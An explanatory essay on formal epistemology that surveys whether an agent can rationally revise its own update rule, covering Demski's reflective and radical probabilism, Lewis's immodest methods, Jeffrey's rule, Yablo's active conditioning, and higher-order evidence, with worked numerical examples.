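Demski tries to give an agent a way to learn about norms and facts together. In *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, he considers AI systems that learn what to do from people's feedback. Any feedback may be wrong, including feedback about how to interpret feedback. People may also want to tell a system that its reasoning was bad, even if they can't find anything wrong with its answer.

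A Bayesian system can accept one kind of criticism of its reasoning, an instruction to discard a hypothesis, but it doesn't learn anything general from it. Suppose it has four hypotheses with a credence of 0.25 each, and two of them share a fault. If someone tells it to discard one of those two, the remaining three each rise to 0.333, including the other faulty one.

A designer could add a second level of hypotheses about which first-level hypotheses are faulty. The system could then generalize from the criticism, but the second level might also have faults, which nobody could correct in the same way. Demski therefore wants hypotheses that make claims both about the world and about how to evaluate hypotheses, including themselves.

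When a reader asked why this was difficult, Demski answered that it seems to violate Bayes' law. We can see why by adding a rule C to the coin example. Like B, it gives heads 0.4, and all three rules start with a weight of 1/3. Suppose A also includes the claim that C's reasoning is bad. The coin lands heads, and conditionalizing takes A to 0.5 and B and C to 0.25 each. Conditionalizing must keep B and C equal because they gave heads the same probability. But the agent is now more confident in A, which includes the claim against C. If the agent takes this into account, C's weight has to fall below B's.

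Someone who wants to keep conditionalization can ask what A's criticism of C means. If it means that C will make poor forecasts, it is a claim about the world, and a larger prior can include it. If it means only that nobody ought to reason as C does, it has no obvious likelihood, and the agent faces the problem of norms again. Demski says it is quite unclear how the updating should work, though he doesn't claim that the problem would take years to solve.

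His proposal also makes endorsement circular, since the weight of a hypothesis can depend on that same weight. Suppose only A and B are in play, and the coin has landed heads once since they started level, so that their weights by record alone are 0.667 and 0.333. The agent lets the rules vote on each other in proportion to their final weights, and it gives these votes a share s of the decision. If each rule votes for itself, A's final weight w must satisfy

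$$w = (1-s) \times 0.667 + s\,w.$$

When each rule votes for itself, the only solution for any s below 1 is w = 0.667, so the votes make no difference. If s is 1, every value of w is a solution, and the evidence has no influence. The votes matter when a rule supports its rival. With s at 0.5, A's weight rises to 0.833 if both rules vote for A and falls to 0.333 if both vote for B.

The rules' votes now affect how much the agent trusts the rules, but the formula that combines those votes with the rules' records is fixed. The agent could also use the votes to set the value of s, but it would still need a procedure for counting them. Demski's first attempt at a system that learns at every level had a similar limitation. It turned each piece of feedback into a change of weights by a method that later learning couldn't revise, and he considered this its most significant problem.

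A reader of Demski's essay suggested a system that keeps a log of its thoughts. One component would read the log, judge it and modify the system. The component would sometimes modify itself, and could remove its own ability to make good changes. Another reader thought that an agent that is part of the world it reasons about must see itself as made of parts that might be broken, so it must be able to revise any one of them. Carroll's story doesn't rule this out, as long as some other part is working during the repair.

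## Can an agent have reason to replace its own way of updating?

An agent has to use its old update rule to judge whether a new one is better, because at first it has no other. Some philosophers think that a rule worth trusting always comes out best when used to compare itself with others. If so, an agent with a good rule never has reason to replace it, and neither do many agents with bad ones.

### Methods that recommend themselves

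*Immodest Inductive Methods* (David Lewis, 1971) describes when an agent has reason to replace its way of updating. An inductive method takes evidence and returns credences, which we can use to estimate how accurate various methods will be. Lewis called a method *immodest* if, by its own estimates, it is at least as accurate as any rival. If you want accurate beliefs and you trust a method that isn't immodest, you should switch to one that it estimates is more accurate. If the new method's estimates favor a third, you should switch again, and you can stop only at an immodest method. Lewis compared a modest method to a consumer magazine that nobody could go on trusting completely, because it recommends a rival magazine and rates itself unacceptable.

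Under a strictly proper score, any method that returns probabilistic credences has the lowest expected loss when that loss is calculated with its own credences. Suppose a coin has landed heads three times, and rule A gives heads a probability of 0.8 on the next toss while rule B gives 0.4. The expected Brier loss under A's credences is 0.16 for A and 0.32 for B. Under B's credences, it is 0.24 for B and 0.40 for A. An agent that follows either rule will therefore keep it, even though B's forecast doesn't depend on the earlier tosses.

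In *How to Disagree about How to Disagree* (2010), Adam Elga considered a magazine that recommends one toaster but also tells readers to follow a rival magazine, which recommends a different one. Readers can't follow all of this advice. Elga argued that a fundamental rule for forming beliefs would be inconsistent in the same way if it ever required people to follow a different rule, because it would then require two responses to the same evidence. He concluded that a fundamental rule has to be dogmatic about its own correctness, and for this reason he exempted his view about disagreement from itself.

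Critics find the exemption arbitrary. Disagreement is supposed to matter because it suggests that someone may have made a mistake, and philosophers can make mistakes about disagreement as easily as about anything else. Elga could reply that every fundamental rule needs the same exemption. But then supporters of every other consistent rule can claim it too, so his argument doesn't help anyone tell whether their own rule is good. The argument also leaves an agent free to replace any rule that isn't fundamental, such as a habit of trusting barometers.

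### Can an ideal agent doubt its own rationality?

In *A modesty proposal*, Carr (2019) uses "modesty" for the claim that ideally rational agents can be uncertain whether they are rational. In her example, Jane has a credence of 0.5 in some hypothesis. A reliable friend tells her that someone almost certainly put "agnosticillin" in her tea, a drug that makes people's credences too high or too low for their evidence without their noticing. In fact, nobody drugged Jane, and 0.5 is the right credence. She has no more reason to think it is too high than too low, so she needn't change it, but it seems she should doubt whether it is rational.

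This doubt is hard to explain if the norms of belief come from the pursuit of accuracy. Carr assumes that an ideal agent knows how to measure accuracy, knows the correct decision rule, and is certain of whatever follows from its certainties. For example, Pettigrew has argued that an agent should choose the prior whose worst possible accuracy is best. An ideal agent that knew this could deduce that it should start with equal credence in each of the most specific possibilities. It could also work through Greaves and Wallace's proof and become certain of how to update. It could not then doubt its prior or its update rule.

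Carr does allow for doubt about what one's evidence is. Greaves and Wallace evaluate a set of credences even in worlds where the agent doesn't hold them, but in each world they consider only the evidence the agent receives there. Carr sees no good reason to treat credences and evidence differently. In her version, the agent also evaluates its response to a piece of evidence in worlds where that evidence is true but the agent receives different evidence. The best policy then need not make the agent certain of what its evidence was. Carr thinks the accuracy approach may be unable to accommodate doubt about priors and update rules, and that this may count against it.

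Her argument works only if the agent can deduce everything that follows from what it knows. An agent that hasn't found Greaves and Wallace's proof, or isn't sure it has understood the proof, can still wonder whether conditionalization is the best rule.

### A fair coin and two wrong hypotheses

Demski's *Reflective Bayesianism* (2021) distinguishes between reasoning by a rule and endorsing it. A *simple Bayesian* has credences that obey the laws of probability and updates them by conditionalization. A *reflective Bayesian* also believes whatever would justify reasoning this way. Similarly, mathematicians who use set theory would stop using it if they seriously doubted its consistency, even though the theory can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

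A reflective Bayesian might believe, for instance, that one of its hypotheses is the best and that it will eventually settle on that one. Demski has an example where this is false. An agent watching a coin considers only two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 1/3 and that it is 2/3, and gives each a credence of 0.5. In fact the coin is fair. Heads is twice as likely if the chance is 2/3, so each head doubles the odds in favour of that hypothesis and each tail halves them. After h heads and t tails, the odds are

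$$\frac{P(\text{chance is } 2/3)}{P(\text{chance is } 1/3)} = 2^{\,h-t}.$$

| Surplus of heads | Odds in favour of 2/3 | Credence in 2/3 | Forecast for heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 0.667 | 0.556 |
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 0.889 | 0.630 |
| 10 | 1024 to 1 | 0.999 | 0.666 |

With a fair coin, the surplus is a random walk, which returns to zero infinitely often but also strays further from it as time goes on. After 10,000 tosses, there is about a 93% chance that the odds favour one hypothesis by at least 1024 to 1. The agent becomes almost certain of something false, drifts back to even odds, and then becomes almost certain again, perhaps of the opposite, without ever settling.

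Anyone who knows the coin is fair can see that the agent would do better to stop conditionalizing. If it kept its credence in each hypothesis at 0.5, it would forecast heads at 0.5 and have a Brier loss of 0.25 per toss, compared with an average of about 0.278 when it is nearly certain of either hypothesis.

The agent can't see this from its own prior. It is certain that the coin is biased, so it expects to learn which way and reduce its loss to 0.222. Even 5,000 heads in 10,000 tosses would leave it certain of this. Such a result is extremely unlikely on both hypotheses, but equally so, and conditionalization only compares them with each other. The agent would therefore return to even odds between them.

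In a dialogue in Demski's *Radical Probabilism* (2020), a defender of conditionalization says that the agent needn't worry about this case because it gives the case a probability of zero. The reply is that the real world is never among an agent's hypotheses, because it is too big to represent. Two agents playing rock-paper-scissors, for example, can't both predict each other perfectly. The defender then says that a good prior only needs to contain a best hypothesis. Rule A, which estimates the chance of heads from past tosses, will settle on the right value for a coin of any bias. But if the coin lands heads 5 times, then tails 25 times, then heads 125 times, and so on, rule A's forecasts will swing between about 1/6 and 5/6 forever.

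According to Demski, a simple Bayesian can recognize that it may never settle and so prefer a non-Bayesian change. An agent with only the two hypotheses about the coin can't do this, because its prior assigns zero probability to swinging between them forever. The agent would also need a belief about its own reasoning, such as that its list of hypotheses may be incomplete. It could then add the hypothesis that the coin is fair, with a credence of 0.01. If half of the next 100 tosses were heads, conditionalization would raise that credence to about 0.78, and after another 100 such tosses it would be above 0.99. So the agent may need to depart from conditionalization only once.

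### Better credences from thinking alone

Lewis's argument compares an agent's credences with rival credences that the agent can specify. But *Reflective Bayesianism* points out that an agent can think someone else knows more than it does without knowing what that person believes.

The same is true of computations. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.5 that a certain large number is prime. Keeping this credence has an expected Brier loss of 0.25, and jumping to 0 or 1 has an expected loss of 0.5. Adopting the answer of a perfectly reliable algorithm has an expected loss of zero. The agent therefore has reason to replace its credence, although it can't yet say with what. An agent whose credences fully obeyed the laws of probability would gain nothing from the algorithm, because it would already know the answer.

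Demski uses this point against an argument that updateless agents would never want to change themselves because they already pick the policy that is best by their prior. But such an agent may not know which policy it will pick. Suppose the umbrella-carrier on the stairs has not yet compared its four policies and expects to run out of time and choose one at random. Its expected utility is then 5.8, the average of the four. If it already knows that never taking the umbrella is worth 7, it should commit to that policy now, even though a full comparison would show that another is worth 7.6.

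An updateless agent might also want to become an agent that thinks for longer. If counterfactual mugging uses a hard mathematical claim instead of a coin, an agent that thinks for longer may work out whether the claim is true and choose a different policy.

### Changing your mind without a plan

Richard Jeffrey thought that the standard theory of updating was too narrow. He called it *dogmatic probabilism*, because it requires every rational change of belief to come from learning something with certainty. His alternative, *radical probabilism*, starts with the rule for uncertain evidence that the umbrella-carrier used in the dim hall. If experience changes an agent's credences in a set of exclusive possibilities E₁ to Eₙ that cover every case, its new credence in any proposition A is

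$$P_{\text{new}}(A) = \sum_{i} P_{\text{new}}(E_i)\, P_{\text{old}}(A \mid E_i).$$

In Jeffrey's example, which Yablo also discusses, someone looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight. Their credences that it is green, blue or violet change from 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40 to 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. Suppose they think the cloth will sell with probability 0.8 if it is violet and 0.4 otherwise. Jeffrey's rule then lowers their credence that it will sell from 0.56 to 0.42.

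The rule assumes *rigidity*, which here means that the glance changes the agent's view of the colour but not its view of how likely each colour is to sell. Oddly, the order of the evidence can also matter. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.5 in each of two propositions and 0.3 that both are true. If it raises the first to 0.6 and then the second to 0.6, the first ends up at about 0.615. If it reverses the order, the second ends up at about 0.615 and the first at 0.6.

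Jeffrey avoided this by having people report the strength of their evidence instead of their new credences. Suppose you think the odds are 3 to 1 that an artefact came from Earth rather than from aliens. A metallurgist's tests favour Earth by 4 to 1, and an anthropologist's study favours aliens by 2 to 1. If the two reports are independent, you can multiply your odds by both ratios to get 6 to 1 in favour of Earth, whichever report came first.

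Radical probabilism doesn't always require rigidity. A diachronic Dutch book works only if the bookmaker knows how the agent will respond to the evidence. But someone who saw a convincing proof of a claim they had thought false might have no idea in advance what they would conclude. *Radical Probabilism* calls changes of this kind *fluid* and holds that no single fluid change is irrational unless it raises a credence from zero. Richard Bradley (2005), in *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning*, argues that rigidity can fail when a change in one belief gives an agent reason to change its conditional beliefs. He regards conditionalization and Jeffrey's rule as tools in the "art of judgment" rather than valid rules of inference.

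An agent's present credence must still equal its expectation of its future credence, since a bookmaker could profit from any drift the agent could predict. Its credences must also settle eventually. If the coin is fair, the agent with the two hypotheses about it breaks this second requirement. A bookmaker can buy a £1 ticket on the 2/3 hypothesis from the agent for 33p whenever there is one surplus tail, sell it back for 67p once there is one surplus head, and repeat this forever. But if the chance of heads were 1/3, he would probably end up holding a worthless ticket. The agent thinks this might happen, so the trades don't guarantee a loss in every case it considers possible. This argument, too, has force only for agents that take seriously the possibility that all their hypotheses are wrong.

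A radical probabilist trusts the conclusions it will reach by thinking further, but it would refuse a psychedelic pill that changed its beliefs arbitrarily. Demski admits that people often can't say exactly which changes to their beliefs continue their reasoning and which disrupt it.

In the dialogue, the defender of conditionalization also objects that anyone building an artificial intelligence needs a formula for updating, and that because a formula is predictable, the system's changes of belief would have to be rigid. Demski answers that an agent may know every line of a program and still be unable to predict its result before running it to the end.

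*Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant and colleagues, describes an algorithm that works this way. It treats credences in mathematical sentences as prices in a market. Each day, it sets prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. For example, if sentences priced at 80p kept turning out true 90% of the time, a trader could profit by buying them, so the algorithm must correct this pattern. Its credences eventually settle, but on any given day they obey the laws of probability only roughly.

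The algorithm doesn't conditionalize a fixed prior on each day's proofs, so it shows that beliefs can change in an orderly way without a Bayesian update rule. But it is still fixed machinery, because although the traders can correct the prices, nothing in the market selects the procedure that turns their trades into prices.

### Evidence that comes with a hint

Yablo also rejects rigidity, but he proposes a definite rule to replace conditionalization. In his example, Al, Betty and Cleo each toss a coin, and you have bet that all three will land heads. You then learn that Al's coin or Betty's landed heads. Conditionalization raises your credence that both did from 1/4 to 1/3, and your credence that you have won from 1/8 to 1/6.

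Yablo thinks this is right if you learn it from a sign stating that the coins did not both land tails. But suppose a curtain hides one coin, and you see the other land heads but can't tell whose it is. The hidden coin is equally likely to have landed either way, so your credence that both landed heads should be 1/2, and your credence that you have won should be 1/4.

His rule, *active conditioning*, averages over what the experience might have shown you. Let O be the experience and m a fact, or combination of facts, that it might have presented:

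$$P_{\text{new}}(H) = \sum_{m} P_{\text{new}}(O \text{ shows exactly } m)\, P_{\text{old}}(H \mid O \text{ shows exactly } m).$$

You are equally likely to have seen Al's heads or Betty's. Your credence in winning is 1/4 given either one, so the average is also 1/4.

Conditionalizing on everything you learned, including that the visible coin landed heads, also gives 1/4, so conditionalization can handle this example. Yablo objects that in general a full description of what someone learned would be bafflingly complex, and nobody has prior credences about such descriptions. He also rejects the advice to conditionalize only when the evidence contains no hints about how it came to be true, because to check for hints you would already need to know which credences you should end up with.

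The two approaches differ more sharply when a doctor says that your ankle is "sprained, or sprained and broken". This is logically equivalent to saying that it is sprained, so conditionalizing on it leaves your credence in a break unchanged at, say, 0.5. Active conditioning raises it to 0.75 if the doctor's statement is equally likely to reflect signs of a sprain alone or of both injuries. Here, too, a Bayesian with some prior opinion about how doctors talk could conditionalize on the fact that the doctor chose those words.

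### Evidence that your reasoning is faulty

Suppose a doctor has just diagnosed an embolism when someone points out that she hasn't slept for 36 hours. She seems to have good reason to become less confident. But if her credence in the diagnosis is 0.9, and she is certain that it is, the laws of probability require her credence in the diagnosis, conditional on her having that credence, to be 0.9 too. She therefore has no way to regard 0.9 as too high.

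Sherrilyn Roush offers a solution in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt*. She uses a *calibration curve*, which gives the objective probability y that a claim q is true when the person has a credence of x in it. Psychologists measure such curves and find that highly confident people tend to be overconfident. With P for the doctor's credences and PR for objective probability, Roush's principle is

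$$P\big(q \mid P(q)=x \text{ and } PR(q \mid P(q)=x)=y\big) = y.$$

If the doctor is right 70% of the time when she makes a diagnosis with 90% confidence after a sleepless night, she should lower her credence to 0.7. The same rule can raise the credence of someone who tends to be underconfident. Roush derives the rule from the laws of probability and the principle that credences should match known objective probabilities. It avoids the problem with 0.9 because it uses a separate measure of reliability and allows the doctor to be very slightly unsure what her own credence is.

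A 1982 result by the statistician Philip Dawid shows why a separate measure is needed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemic Self-Doubt*, he showed that a coherent forecaster must not revise its forecasts because of a finite record, however poor. The agent with the two hypotheses about the coin may have forecast heads with probability 0.666 on thousands of tosses and been right only half the time, but it has to keep that forecast. With Roush's principle, it could move to 0.5, but it would first need some credence that it was miscalibrated, a possibility its original prior left out.

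On this approach, evidence of faulty reasoning gives an agent reason to correct its credences but not to give up conditionalization, because the doctor corrects her credences by conditionalizing on her record.

In *Higher-order evidence and non-ideal rationality*, Schwarz argues that an ideal agent can't receive evidence that it has misjudged what its evidence supports. He thinks facts about what evidence supports are like theorems, so they have a probability of 1 that nothing can lower, just as nothing can be evidence that 23 times 17 isn't 391. An agent that always believes what its evidence supports should therefore ignore anyone who says it has miscalculated.

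Schwarz limits this conclusion to ideal agents who know they are ideal. Real people can't work out everything their evidence supports, and he thinks they should usually become less confident when they learn that they may have made a mistake. An ideal agent with good reason to think it isn't ideal should do the same. So an agent can't use his argument to justify ignoring criticism unless it knows that it is ideal.

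In *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* (2025), Miriam Schoenfield asks whether such an agent could treat its own reasoning as an instrument. In her version of the oxygen-deprived pilot example, the pilot starts with a credence of 0.5 that she has enough fuel to reach Los Angeles. She reads her dials, reasons correctly, and becomes confident that she does. Ground control then wrongly tells her that she has been short of oxygen, and adds that pilots in this condition do no better than chance at interpreting such dials. Many philosophers think she should go back to 0.5.

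Conditionalization doesn't obviously take her there. Before take-off, she would have said that the state of her brain during the flight had no bearing on how much fuel a given set of readings indicated. By that prior, the dials still make it very likely that she has enough, whatever ground control says. But suppose she treats her conclusion as a reading from an instrument that is right with probability r. If her credence before the reading was p, her credence after a reading of "enough fuel" should be

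$$\frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)(1-r)}.$$

If p is 0.5 and r is 0.95, the result is 0.95. Once she learns that r is 0.5, the result equals p for any p, so she returns to 0.5.

This calculation leaves out what the dials showed. If the pilot also conditionalized on that, using her pre-flight prior, she would become confident again. Schoenfield argues that treating reasoning as an instrument doesn't work if the pilot is uncertain about what it is rational to believe on her evidence. On the usual Bayesian account, a rational prior already settles what the dials support, so an instrument reading about what they support would add no information. Schoenfield suggests keeping the instrument model but no longer describing the pilot as uncertain about what rationality requires.

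An agent might be able to treat any one of its conclusions this way, but probably not all of them at once. The pilot relies on her own reasoning to understand the call from ground control and to work out what it means for her credence about the fuel, and a lack of oxygen could affect that reasoning too.
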